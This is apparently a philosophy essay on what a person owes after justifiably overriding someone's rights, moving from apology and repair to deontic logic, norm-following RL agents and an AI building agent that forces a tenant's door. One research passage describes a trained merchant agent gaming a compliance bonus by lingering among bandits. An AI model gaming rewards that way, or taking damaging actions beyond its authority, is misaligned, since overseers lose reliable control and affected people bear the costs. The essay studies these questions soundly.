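The owner might prefer to let the hiker off. Helmreich (2013) points out in *More than Words* that a victim can forgive one residual duty and keep another, for instance by refusing the money but still expecting an apology. An owner who heard how close the hiker came to dying might well tear up her cheque, but he can't make that choice if he thinks she was a burglar who felt guilty.

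Another reason is that the hiker judged her own case while cold and frightened. Perhaps there was an unlocked shelter with a stove two hundred metres further on. If so, she was justified on the evidence but not on the facts, and the owner may be the only person who can tell her. Without her account, he cannot question the break-in. A burglar might also claim there was a storm, so her account should include details he can check.

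These reasons can all be absent. Suppose the hiker was plainly right about the danger, and she replaces the glass, food and chairs so exactly that she leaves no trace. Saying nothing still seems a little high-handed. The owner normally decides who enters the cabin, and for three days she decided for him. He can't agree or disagree with her decision until he knows about it. This seems to be the point of Thomson's remark about whose land it is.

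Legal rules about notice often serve one of these purposes more than the others. In California, a driver who damages an unattended car must either find its owner, or leave a note in a conspicuous place and tell the police. The note must give her name and address and describe the circumstances. The rule applies whether or not she was careless. It mainly helps the owner collect compensation. A name and address would be enough for that, but the description of the circumstances also lets him form a view about what happened.

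Doctors sometimes treat an unconscious patient who can't consent. In 2008, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, advised them to tell such a patient what they had done, and why, once she was well enough to understand. She may have lost nothing and be owed no money, and it is debatable whether the doctors infringed a claim of hers. But they made a decision about her body that she would normally have made herself, and the explanation allows her to respond to it. If she objects to blood transfusions, for example, she can make sure that nobody gives her another.

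A duty to disclose can itself be overridden, at least for a time. American federal officers who search a home with a warrant normally have to leave a copy of it, which gives the occupant a chance to challenge the search. A judge can postpone this notice if telling the occupant immediately might, for instance, lead him to destroy evidence. The first delay is usually no longer than 30 days, though the judge can extend it. The officers still have to tell him eventually, and they can't set the length of the delay themselves. The hiker's duty could work similarly. If she had broken into the cabin to hide from a violent husband, she could reasonably wait until she was safe before telling the owner she had been there.

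These rules are weak evidence about morality, since legislators also have practical aims, such as discouraging drivers from fleeing. But they suggest that notice is not merely a step towards payment. The patient and the occupant are entitled to it even if nobody owes them anything else.

### Regret without fault

Philosophers have said much more about what an infringer should feel. Bernard Williams argued in a 1965 article, *Ethical Consistency*, that a conflict between two obligations is more like a conflict between desires than one between beliefs. Someone who finds that two of his beliefs conflict gives one up as false and has no reason to miss it. If he can satisfy only one of two desires, the other can survive as regret for what he missed. Williams thought obligations could survive in the same way. The regret of someone who has acted for the best suggests that the obligation he set aside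 was real. Philosophers call what survives the *moral remainder*, or moral residue.

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Marcus argued that a set of moral rules is consistent if there are some possible circumstances in which people could obey all of them. An actual dilemma therefore doesn't show that the rules contradict each other, and a person caught in one can be bound by both rules. Guilt about the broken rule is then appropriate, and Marcus thought it was useful because it motivates people to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer of these conflicts arise.

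Thomson holds that the unmet claim alone explains why amends are owed. Williams and Marcus asked whether one "ought" has "eliminated" or "erased" the other. Thomson objects that asking this assumes the other "ought" existed, since only something that existed can be erased.

If her doubts about guilt without fault are right, a blameless person's guilt rests on the mistaken belief that they were at fault. Without that belief, the feeling is properly called regret, not guilt.

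Thomson does allow for remorse about what someone does later. A person who could compensate the rights-holder and doesn't is at fault for failing to do so, even if breaking the promise was permissible. The same seems true of disclosure. If the hiker could easily have written to the owner and never did, she has a reason to feel guilty about her silence, though not about breaking the window.

Williams later gave the name *agent-regret* to a feeling between ordinary regret and guilt. For example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The people at the roadside are horrified, but the driver feels something they don't, because he is the one who did it.

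Helmreich tries to explain why agent-regret is reasonable even though nobody else should criticise the driver. He argues that a decent person is always engaged in a project of not harming others. This usually takes no effort, but she is ready to brake, step aside or choose a different word as soon as harm seems likely. If she does harm someone, she has done what she was trying hard not to do, so she is displeased with herself.

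Helmreich compares the driver to a man with an injured shoulder who has to keep his arm down while it heals. When a vase starts to fall, the man instinctively reaches up to catch it and ruins his recovery. He may be furious with himself even though he agrees that nobody could blame him. Helmreich concludes that a self-critical state is different from a self-critical judgment, so the driver can be in that state without judging himself to be at fault.

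This is a good answer to Thomson if she means that every self-critical feeling requires a belief that one is at fault. But she could accept everything he says about the driver and still decline to call the feeling guilt, in which case they would disagree only about the word "guilt".

The shoulder example also suggests that agent-regret is a poor sign of an infringement. The man whose shoulder hits the vase did not act against anyone's claim, yet he feels much as the driver does. The strength of the feeling seems to depend mainly on how bad the result was and how much the person wanted to avoid it. A hiker who lay awake for months over a broken pane of glass would need reassurance, but the man in Thomson's tank example, who kills a child to save his own life, might never get over it.

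Agent-regret may be the wrong name for what the hiker feels. In the standard cases, according to *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, the agent is causally but not morally responsible for the outcome. But the hiker broke the window on purpose and would do it again. People often tell someone like the driver that it was just an accident, and Jake Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, examines how that reply can respect the driver's role as an agent. Nobody could say this to the hiker, whose friends would instead tell her that she had no choice or that she did the right thing.

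### Apologising for the right decision

If the hiker did the right thing, it is not obvious that she can apologise for it. Philippa Foot would neither make restitution nor apologise for the appointment she missed while helping an accident victim. She would say she was sorry, meaning that she regretted missing it, but she writes that "if it was not my fault I do not apologize".

Thomson criticises the refusal to make restitution, on the ground that nobody may charge others the full cost of her altruism. She doesn't comment on whether Foot should apologise, and the two may disagree only about restitution, because Thomson's own view of guilt gives her some reason to agree with Foot about apology. If an apology expresses remorse, and remorse requires believing that one was at fault, then a blameless person has no remorse to express.

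Other writers agree with Foot about apology. According to *Reconciliation*, a genuine apology typically expresses the recognition that the person apologising acted wrongly, so nobody owes an apology for an act that was wrong only in hindsight. Its example is a doctor who follows all the medical evidence and gives a treatment that kills the patient through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The doctor can be sorry about the outcome but has nothing to apologise for.

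That seems right about the doctor. But the patient presumably agreed to the treatment, so the doctor infringed no claim by giving it, whereas the cabin's owner didn't agree to anything. The doctor's case shows that a bad result alone doesn't call for an apology, but it doesn't settle whether an unmet claim does.

Zack Davis uses a different test in *Contra Pace on When to Apologize*. He thinks a sincere apology implies some change in behaviour. He is replying to Ben Pace, who thinks a person can apologise by accepting the harm he did as a debt of his own, even if he means to go on behaving in the same way. If a conference organiser decides not to provide kosher food and stands by the decision, her "I'm sorry about that" is, on Davis's view, polite sympathy and can't be a true apology unless she intends to do better next time.

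By this test the hiker seems unable to apologise, because she would break in again if she had to. Marcus's idea about the purpose of guilt suggests that she could still apologise by sincerely promising to carry a better tent, or to turn back earlier when the sky looks bad. This works only if she could have prepared better. Feinberg's hiker was caught by a blizzard that nobody expected, and if she was properly equipped, she may have nothing to change.

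Davis asks what a victim could reasonably demand from someone who won't promise not to do it again. The cabin's owner can demand quite a lot, including an honest account and payment for his chairs. One reader of the essay described apologising to a neighbour because an event would be loud until late, and offering her $200, which she seemed to think would make up for the noise. He made no promise about future events, and his apology doesn't look like mere sympathy. Perhaps a promise to change matters most when the victim has reason to fear a repetition, and the cabin's owner has little reason to fear one from a hiker who breaks in only to save her life.

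### Apology without an admission of fault

Helmreich goes further and argues that a blameless person usually should apologise, or at least say something similar. He quotes Adam Smith, who wrote that people regard making no apology in such cases as "the highest brutality". Helmreich thinks the insult lies in what the person does after the harm. Someone who injures another person and then carries on as if nothing had happened treats her as a person it was fine to have injured, even if he is privately horrified and simply in a hurry.

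Saying sorry can prevent the insult, according to Helmreich, because of four features:

1. The injurer interrupts what he was doing.
2. He refuses to accept what happened.
3. He does this as something he has to do, whether or not he feels like it.
4. He addresses it to the victim.

A person who justifiably overrides a right can give notice, explain and apologise without admitting fault. Helmreich notes that victims often say there was no need to apologise, yet would have been offended if the injurer had walked away. He explains this by saying that the same words can express either an apology for wrongdoing, which the victim rightly rejects, or a simpler gesture, which the victim does not reject.

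One of Helmreich's cases resembles the cabin case. A man takes his neighbour's taxi without permission to get someone to an emergency room, and the neighbour misses a flight and a job interview. Helmreich thinks that never apologising would still be insulting, even after the neighbour has heard the reason and accepted it. If he is right, an explanation can't replace an apology.

Helmreich also recognises a difficulty with the case. It is odd to say that the man refuses to accept what he did, since he chose to do it and was right to. Helmreich answers that the neighbour's loss was an unwanted side effect, and that the man would have avoided it if he could. But taking the taxi was the man's means of reaching the hospital, not a side effect, just as breaking the window was the hiker's means of getting inside. The point that the man would have avoided the loss is better, because people can wish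 they had not needed a certain means. The hiker, for example, would have used an unlocked door if there had been one.

Even so, "unacceptable" is an awkward word for a permissible act. On infringement theory, she can be more precise and truthfully say that the owner had a claim that she stay out and that she didn't respect it. Neither statement implies that she should have acted differently. On a specificationist view, she can express regret for the owner's loss, but she can't truthfully say that she failed to give him something she owed.

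People are less sure that the hiker owes an apology in this sense than they are about the window, so the apology gives infringement theorists weaker support. Foot would presumably deny that the hiker owes one, and Frederick, who defends infringement theory, mentions an apology only from an owner who wrongly turns the hiker away. Helmreich's own explanation also relies on harm rather than claims. He thinks a manager whose superiors make her dismiss 37 of her 40 employees should apologise to them or express regret, although they may have had no claim to keep their jobs. If he is right, an apology can be due where nobody has infringed anything.

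In *Does "Sorry" Incriminate?*, Helmreich (2011) argues that a hiker's apology should not count against her in court, though she might worry that it would. He reasons that full, self-critical apologies are just as appropriate for injurers who were neither careless nor to blame, so an apology is not evidence of liability. He thinks courts have been wrong to admit apologies as evidence, and he proposes a rule of evidence to protect apologies. Many legislatures have passed apology laws for the same purpose, and the one Hong Kong enacted in 2017 also protects statements of fact contained in an apology.

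For the hiker, though, the explanation in her letter is riskier than the apology. Under the American rule she has to pay for the damage even if she was not at fault, so an owner who sues her needs to prove only that she caused it, and she admits that in the explanation. A law that protected only apologies would therefore do little for her, while protecting the facts as well could make it harder for the owner to recover what she owes.

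### Apology in place of payment

Spafford gives apology a larger role, because he denies that an infringer has any special duty to pay. On his account, people should share the loss from a blameless infringement in the same way as a runner's loss from a coyote bite. One objection is that this seems to make claims pointless. He answers that the infringer still has to apologise, whereas a neighbour whom the runner asks to bear part of her loss has nothing to apologise for.

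Jørgensen suggests that making people pay for blameless infringements teaches them to notice reasons they had overlooked, such as the unreliability of a bad social convention. Spafford replies that an apology would probably teach them more, because someone can hand over money without understanding what he did but can't adequately apologize without understanding it. He admits that only evidence about how people respond could settle the matter.

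Spafford's proposal fits his own examples better than it fits the cabin case. In his view, the person who relied on the false email acted impermissibly, though she was not to blame. She can say that she shouldn't have done it and that she didn't know, but the hiker can't say either. If Spafford wants an apology to mark every infringement, including the permissible ones, he needs an account of apology that doesn't require the infringer to admit acting impermissibly. The point about education doesn't carry over either, since the hiker overlooked no reason and has nothing to learn.

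Helmreich's account could supply an apology of this kind, but it would create a problem for Spafford. If the manager has to apologise to the employees she dismisses, apologies mark harm in general and can't serve the purpose he gives them. He would do better to say that an infringer has to acknowledge the claim itself, which the manager doesn't have to do.

An apology may not be able to replace payment. If a wealthy hiker sent the owner a moving letter but no money, the letter would seem hollow. Spafford can partly explain this, because his principle of equal shares would require her to pay at least half of the cost if she were as well off as the owner, and more if she were richer. But the letter seems hollow because she burned the chairs, which has nothing to do with how wealth is distributed. Most people would expect her to offer repair along with the apology.

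Payment can't easily replace an apology either. Helmreich (2015), in *The Apologetic Stance*, imagines that Albie takes Annie's book without asking and later gives her the price of the new copy she had to buy. But Albie would also pay if he thought he could take her things whenever he was willing to pay for them. To avoid treating her that way, he has to show that the money doesn't make everything right. Helmreich thinks a wrongdoer does this when he apologizes, by presenting whatever repair he can make as less than he owes and asking the victim to accept it anyway.

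This also explains what is wrong with leaving only cash on the cabin table. A hiker who pays and says nothing acts as if the owner had only a right to be left alone or paid, like the liability-right Gaus proposed for the storm case. If he had only that right, her silence is at worst bad manners. But if he had a claim that she stay out, she has replaced what she used without acknowledging that claim.

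The full version of Albie's apology would still be too strong for her, because it implies that the taking was unacceptable at any price, and she thinks, correctly, that saving her life was a good enough reason for it. She can accept only the weaker part, that money is a second best and that the owner was entitled to find his cabin as he left it.

A custom that Helmreich takes from the Palestinian philosopher Sari Nusseibeh suggests that a payment can sometimes convey this message by itself. Nusseibeh slightly injured an elderly woman in a car accident, and everyone agreed that he was blameless. Custom still required him to apologise to her family and offer them millions of dollars, and it required the family to refuse. The offer was far more than the injury could have cost, so nobody could mistake it for a price. The same words or sums can mean different things in different places, so we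 should not conclude that the hiker must use one particular formula.

### A letter to the owner

These acts are easy to confuse in English because "sorry" can express sympathy, regret or apology. Separating them shows what the hiker can honestly write.

| Act | What she might write | What she is accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "I broke your back window on Tuesday and stayed for three nights. I have boarded it up. My address is below." | That the owner should know what happened and who did it |
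| Explanation | "The blizzard caught me on the ridge and I would have frozen." | That she needs a good reason, which he may check |
| Expression of regret | "I'm sorry you have lost your chairs." | That his loss is a bad thing |
| Apology without fault | "It was for you to decide who came in, and I came in without asking. I apologise." | That he had a claim and she did not respect it |
| Apology for wrongdoing | "I should never have done it." | That she acted wrongly, which is false |
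| Offer of repair | "Please tell me what it will cost to put right." | That she owes him for the damage, and that he has a say in how much |
| Thanks | "Your cabin saved my life, and I am grateful it was there." | That she benefited from something of his |

The notice and the explanation belong together, but the hiker could give one without the other. A note with only her address and a description of the damage would let the owner send a bill, but would leave him wondering whether she broke in for fun. She also has to volunteer the explanation. Helmreich describes a man who betrays a friend's secret. When the friend tracks him down, he answers all her questions truthfully and agrees that it was wrong and that he regrets it, but he still hasn't apologised, because he says this only in response to her questions. An owner who had to trace the hiker through the mountain rescue service might likewise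 feel that she hadn't apologised.

A neighbour who had read about the storm, or anyone else, could write the expression of regret, but only the hiker can apologise, because only she entered the cabin without the owner's permission. If specificationists are right, she should leave out the apology, though the owner would probably not object to it.

Feinberg thought the hiker would naturally thank the owner, but the owner gave her nothing, and people don't usually thank someone for what they took from him. The thanks don't favour either theory of rights. On infringement theory, she took something he had a claim to keep from her, so "thank you" sounds presumptuous. A specificationist would say he had no right to keep her out, but people often thank someone for what he was bound to provide. She should word her thanks carefully, because "Thank you for letting me stay" would be untrue, and an owner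 who had just swept up the glass might reasonably resent it.

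## Overridden duties and duties of repair in formal logic

On infringement theory, the hiker owes the owner money and an explanation because she owed it to him to stay out and did not. Logicians call a duty that arises when another duty is unmet a *contrary-to-duty* obligation. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, cannot represent even a simple one.

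### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's puzzle concerns a man, here called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences can all be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good formal translation should preserve both features.

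In standard deontic logic, "it ought to be that A", written O*A*, means that A is true in every ideal alternative to the actual situation. If O(*A* → *B*) and O*A* are both true, then so is O*B*. The logic also rules out O*A* together with O¬*A*, because, as *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) explains, there would then be no ideal alternative at all. With *h* for "Jones helps" and *t* for "Jones tells them", the most literal translation is:

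1. O*h*
2. O(*h* → *t*)
3. ¬*h* → O¬*t*
4. ¬*h*

Lines 1 and 2 give O*t*, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. Lines 3 and 4 give O¬*t*, so he ought not to. The translation is inconsistent, although the English sentences are not.

Giving sentences 2 and 3 the same form makes one of the four sentences redundant. If 3 becomes O(¬*h* → ¬*t*), the contradiction disappears, but 3 now follows from 1. Jones goes in every ideal alternative, so any statement about what happens there if he doesn't go is trivially true, including that he burns his neighbours' house down. Worse, O*t* still follows, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming even though he stays at home. If 2 instead becomes *h* → O*t*, it follows from 4, because this logic counts every conditional with a false "if" part as true.

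The difficulty comes from defining every duty by ideal alternatives. Nobody in those alternatives has anything to make up for, so they contain no information about how to make amends.

Logicians have proposed many solutions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups by what they revise, such as the "ought", the "if" or the treatment of time. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) criticizes many of them as too complex, given how easily people handle such cases. A solution based on time might hold that Jones's duty to go lapses once it is too late to set out, and that his duty to keep quiet begins only then. This works less well for James Forrester's 1984 example, in which Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently, because Smith has to be gentle during the killing, not afterwards.

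Another solution ranks outcomes from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. Parent (2026) calls such systems preference-based and contrasts them with norm-based systems, which work from an explicit list of rules. Suppose the best outcome is that Jones says he is coming and goes, and that staying at home and keeping quiet is better than staying at home after promising to come. Given that he stays at home, he ought to do whatever he does in the best outcomes in which he stays there, which is to keep quiet.

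### Exceptions, overrides and breaches

A formal system has to distinguish three people before it can be used to determine who owes the cabin's owner anything. A friend whom the owner has invited has no duty to stay out. A burglar has that duty and breaches it. According to infringement theory, the hiker also has the duty, but something more important outweighs it.

Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, argued that logicians need to distinguish an obligation that is *cancelled* because another obligation overrides it from one that is only *overshadowed* because someone violates it. Van der Torre explained in his 1997 thesis that a violated obligation still exists but is "no longer in force as a cue for action". For example, it is useless to tell a burglar who is already in the kitchen not to enter, but he still has the duty he broke.

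The distinction matters because exceptions and contrary-to-duty rules can look alike on paper. Suppose a cabin has three rules:

- Do not burn the furniture.
- If you burn any furniture, burn only the broken chair.
- If you would otherwise freeze, you may burn furniture.

A common way to handle exceptions is to give the more specific rule precedence. This gives the right result for the rule about freezing. But the rule about the broken chair is also more specific than the general ban, and the two conflict because nobody can burn the chair while burning nothing. A program that gave the broken-chair rule precedence would not count burning the broken chair for fun on a warm evening as wrong. In van der Torre and Tan's terms, the danger of freezing cancels the ban, while burning the chair for fun only overshadows it.

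The hiker does not fit easily into either category. If overriding always cancels a duty, her duty to stay out disappears in the storm, as specificationists believe. An infringement theorist needs a duty that another consideration can overshadow without anyone acting wrongly, and a single ranking of outcomes can't supply one. In the storm, the best outcomes are ones in which the hiker takes shelter, so the ranking does not distinguish her from the invited friend. It can still place paying above not paying, but nothing in it represents the owner's claim. The infringement theorist could add a separate ranking for claims, which would fit Thomson's view that a claim does not settle what someone ought to do.

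### Do this or, failing that, repair it

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced an operator for repair, written ⊗. The formula *A* ⊗ *B* means that *A* is obligatory, and that if *A* does not happen, *B* is obligatory as reparation. It resembles "*A* or *B*", except that the order matters. A longer chain, such as *A* ⊗ *B* ⊗ *C*, makes *C* obligatory as a further reparation if *B* does not happen either.

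In its simplest form, their main rule of inference is:

1. In circumstances *X*, *A* is obligatory.
2. In circumstances *Y*, if *A* does not happen, *C* is obligatory.
3. So in circumstances *X* and *Y* together, *A* ⊗ *C*.

In Chisholm's puzzle, the rule combines Jones's duty to go and help with his duty to keep quiet if he doesn't, giving *h* ⊗ ¬*t*. The duty to tell the neighbours applies only if he actually goes, not merely because he ought to, so the system does not derive it if he stays at home. Governatori and Rotolo call a situation in which Jones goes *ideal* with respect to this chain. If he stays at home and says nothing, the situation is *sub-ideal*, because he has broken the primary duty but fulfilled the reparative one. If he stays at home and says he is coming, it is *non-ideal*, because he has broken both. So if he stays, he ought to keep quiet.

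A single breach can require several reparations at once. The cabin case can be written as two chains, stay out ⊗ pay and stay out ⊗ tell the owner, so that a hiker who enters must do both. The single chain stay out ⊗ pay ⊗ tell the owner would be wrong, because it requires her to tell the owner only if she fails to pay. Under that chain, a hiker who left cash but no note would owe nothing more.

Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, proved that a substantial part of the logic that grew out of this work translates into classical modal logic, the family that includes the logic Chisholm criticized. So the operator may add less expressive power than it seems to. Its advantage is that it expresses a duty and its repair in one formula.

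### The cabin encoded twice

The operator makes it possible to write down both theories of the hiker's case with the same reparations. In the specificationist version, the storm is an exception to the duty:

- If there is no storm: stay out ⊗ pay.
- If there is no storm: stay out ⊗ tell.

In the infringement version, the claim has no such exception, and a separate pair of rules connects it with what the hiker ought to do:

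- Stay out ⊗ pay.
- Stay out ⊗ tell.
- If there is no storm, she ought to stay out.
- If there is a storm, she may enter.

The last rule would contradict the others if "may enter" meant "has no duty to stay out", as it does in standard deontic logic. So the chains here must describe what the hiker owes the owner, and "ought" and "may" what is permissible overall. Both versions leave out invited guests, whom each theory would exempt.

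| What happens | Specificationist version | Infringement version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters on a mild afternoon | Wrong; must pay and tell | Wrong; must pay and tell |
| The hiker enters in the storm | Permissible; nothing follows about paying or telling | Permissible; must pay and tell |
| She enters in the storm and leaves cash but no note | Permissible; nothing follows about the note | Permissible; still has to tell |
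| She stays outside in the storm | No duty applies | The owner's claim is met |

The specificationist can get the same results by adding two rules, that someone who enters in a storm must pay and that she must tell the owner. Each theory then has four rules, so the number of rules favours neither. The specificationist's additional rules have no stated connection with the owner's right, whereas in the infringement version the same two chains cover both the hiker and the burglar. But the infringement theorist wrote the reparations into those chains. The logic shows what follows from attaching repair to an unmet claim, but not why it should be attached there.

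The result can also change if each version has, instead of a chain, a plain duty to stay out and a separate rule that whoever enters must pay. Governatori and Rotolo's system combines the two into a chain, and discards the separate rule if the chain covers every case. In the infringement version the chain covers every case, so only the chain remains. In the specificationist version the chain covers only entry without a storm, so the separate rule remains and the hiker must pay as well. That rule is a primary liability in Jaffey's sense, because it does not depend on a duty to stay out.

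The infringement version is also too simple, since it would make the parent who crosses an empty meadow pay for damage he did not cause. If the payment chain is limited to cases with damage, the version implies only that he must tell the landowner, and whether he actually has that duty is a moral question.

### Agents that learn to make up for a breach

Computer scientists have used contrary-to-duty rules to test whether artificial agents can follow norms. Most of this work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. An early method, Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), could fail to capture duties that arise from a breach. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a way to check whether a trained agent has such a duty. The method forces the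 agent to break the primary duty and then tests, from that position, whether the follow-up duty holds. In the paper's example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order.

Giving an agent points for obeying such rules can fail to train it to behave as intended. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore, crosses areas with bandits and sells the goods at a market. In one small version, a rule forbids taking wood, and the merchant earns a bonus for every step on which it does not break the rule. The bonus must exceed about 103 points to make giving up the wood worthwhile. But with any bonus above about 60, the merchant does better by lingering among the bandits and collecting points for not taking wood. No bonus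 works, so the researchers penalized violations instead.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan gave the merchant two rules. It had to keep out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attacked it in one, it had to hand over its goods. They calculated that the smallest penalties that would produce the right behaviour were 2.9 points for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for not handing over the goods. They then forced the merchant towards the market through a dangerous area it could not avoid. It gave up its goods there and went round the next dangerous area.

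In the same study, an exception cancels an agent's penalty for breaking a rule, but an override leaves the penalty in place. Taking wood carried a penalty of 88.1 points. When a permission to take some wood came into force, the merchant earned 88.1 points for using it, so the permitted act had no net penalty. In another test, the rule that the merchant had to reach the market before sunset took priority over the rule to keep out of danger. The merchant crossed one dangerous area to arrive in time and still incurred the penalty. It avoided a second dangerous area, although that route had more to collect.

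Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, combined an override with a follow-up duty in the arcade game Pac-Man. The player normally earns 200 points for eating a ghost. The researchers added three rules:

- Never eat a ghost.
- Eat a ghost before your score reaches 100. (This rule has priority.)
- After eating a ghost, give up a turn.

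They trained agents with two common learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and averaged the results over 20 agents, each of which played 10,000 games.

| Average per game | PPO, no rules | PPO, all three rules | DQN, all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten | 3.64 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Failures to eat one in time | 0.727 | 0.033 | 0.119 |
| Failures to give up a turn | 3.388 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Games won | 85% | 90% | 77% |

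The PPO agents ate about one ghost per game, as the stronger rule required, and almost always gave up a turn afterwards. By contrast, when a different set of rules made blue ghosts an exception, the DQN agents ate about 1.9 blue ghosts per game and hardly any orange ones. An excepted act carries no penalty, so the agent can do it whenever it benefits, whereas an overridden rule keeps its penalty, which discourages the agent from breaking it more often than necessary.

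These agents received a list of 83 facts about the game. Agents trained on images of the screen instead did not become good players under the combinations with conflicting rules. The penalty for not eating a ghost in time arrives long after the decisions that led to it, which makes the connection hard to learn.

The results show that an agent can learn to do something extra after breaking a rule for a good reason, but this hardly counts as repair. The ghost gains nothing when Pac-Man stands still, and the merchant hands its goods to robbers who have no claim to them. The duty to give up a turn also applies whenever Pac-Man eats a ghost, whether or not that broke a rule. Combining this duty with the exception for blue ghosts would have required Pac-Man to stop even after eating a ghost it was permitted to eat. The duty is closer to Jaffey's liability than to a duty that arises from an unmet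 claim.

*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) models how actions create and end obligations, but leaves reparation and the representation of legal contracts for future work.

### When to override and how much to repair

In both encodings of the cabin case, the word "storm" stands for an emergency serious enough to justify breaking in. Before the logic can be applied, somebody has to decide that a blizzard qualifies and a cold drizzle does not. Ranking the rules in advance only moves this decision into the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that gave absolute priority to avoiding collisions would never leave the garage. They therefore weaken the ranking with a number, *b*, which sets how much more a higher-ranked rule counts than the one below it. With a low *b*, the selected agents break the lower-ranked rule far less often and the higher-ranked one only slightly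 more. They used *b* = 10, and formalizing Thomson's "sufficiently" would require a similar number.

The logic also doesn't determine how much repair is owed. The single symbol "pay" in the chain could mean the full cost of the window, Spafford's equal share or a token coin. A system could use a different symbol for each amount, but someone would still have to choose which one to put after ⊗.

An agent's penalties measure what it takes to change its behaviour, so they don't show how much the agent owes. In the test with the sunset deadline, the rule with priority carried a penalty of 15.5 points, while the less important rule about danger carried 57.5. The penalty of 67.7 for keeping the goods has to outweigh what the merchant loses by handing them over. A merchant with a more valuable load would presumably need a larger penalty, even if it owed the same amount.

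## How AI agents could discharge what remains

A property company uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, to manage a block of flats. At two in the morning, sensors detect a burst pipe behind one tenant's kitchen wall, and water is running into the flats below. The agent cannot reach the tenant, so it authorises a locksmith to force his door and close the valve inside. This does $600 of damage to the door, which the tenant had fitted at his own expense, and saves his neighbours $20,000.

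Suppose the water would have cost four neighbours $5,000 each. Under Thomson's High-Threshold Thesis, small gains to different people cannot be added up to justify infringing a right, but each neighbour gains more than eight times what the tenant loses, so the entry looks like a justified override. If 200 neighbours had each stood to lose $100, the total would be the same, but no one's gain would be nearly large enough to justify forcing the door.

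Philosophers disagree about whether a program can owe anybody anything, but the tenant's claim doesn't depend on the answer. His claim is against the company, that nobody force his door on its behalf, so the company owes him whatever duties remain after the override. It still has to work out which of these duties it can leave to the agent, as it might leave a clerk to post a cheque, and which need a person.

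### Before the door gives way

If there is time, the company has to ask the tenant for a release. Within a minute, an agent can telephone, text and email him, ring his emergency contact and ask a neighbour to knock. If the water does $200 of damage a minute, waiting three minutes for a reply costs the neighbours $600, which is as much as the door is worth. But if the locksmith needs 15 minutes to arrive, the agent can send for him at once and keep calling the tenant in the meantime, at no extra loss to the neighbours.

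If the tenant answers, the agent can offer to pay for the door, much as Thomson's manufacturer would offer company D $800. The offer is worth something only if the company will honour it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. A company that lets an agent negotiate should therefore decide beforehand how much the agent may promise.

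On Thomson's view, the tenant's refusal would not make the entry impermissible, just as the landowner's refusal would not stop the parent with the sick child. But the tenant may have a good reason to refuse, such as being two minutes away with a key. The agent should pass a refusal to a manager if one is awake, because the tenant can fairly expect to argue with a person who has the power to change the decision.

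The company could also have asked the tenant months earlier, when he moved in, whom to call in an emergency and whether a neighbour could hold a spare key. If the lease permits emergency entry, he has waived his claim that the company stay out, and the locksmith infringes no right by going in. But the tenant has not necessarily agreed to pay for a broken door. And if every landlord in the city uses the same clause, the company can't learn much about what he wants from the fact that he signed it.

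The agent also has to look for a less intrusive option. A spare key would avoid damaging the door. So would closing the building's main valve, though that might leave forty households without water until morning. If the flat has an electronic lock, the agent could open it remotely without damage. There would then be no repair bill, but the agent would still need to tell the tenant, because someone would have entered his home without asking. Once inside, the locksmith should go only to the valve and secure the door before he leaves.

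An agent knows the building only through its sensors and records, and sensors can fail, so it can ask the neighbour downstairs to check her ceiling before the locksmith starts. If everyone took reasonable care and the pipe turned out not to be leaking, the entry was justified on the evidence but not on the facts. It still seems fair for the company to pay for the door, because it chose the sensor and decided how far to trust it, while the tenant was asleep elsewhere and had no part in either decision.

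### What the developers' rules allow

The property company probably did not build the model that runs its agent. Companies that build such models publish rules for how the models should behave, and these rules affect whether an agent should authorise the entry at all.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, lists three broad kinds of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions (OpenAI, 2025). A model's goals may be misaligned because it has misunderstood what the user wants, so it should consider which actions depend heavily on its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. In an execution error, the model understands the task but carries it out badly, and it can limit the damage by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI expects agents to fill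 in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Breaking a door is a large side effect of following an instruction to look after the building.

OpenAI is more restrictive about suspected crimes. A model may give safety advice to people in danger, but it should not intervene on its own initiative, even when the crime is very serious, because it could act on a false assumption or invade someone's privacy. An agent that sees only part of the situation could make the same mistakes about a burst pipe, even though no crime is involved.

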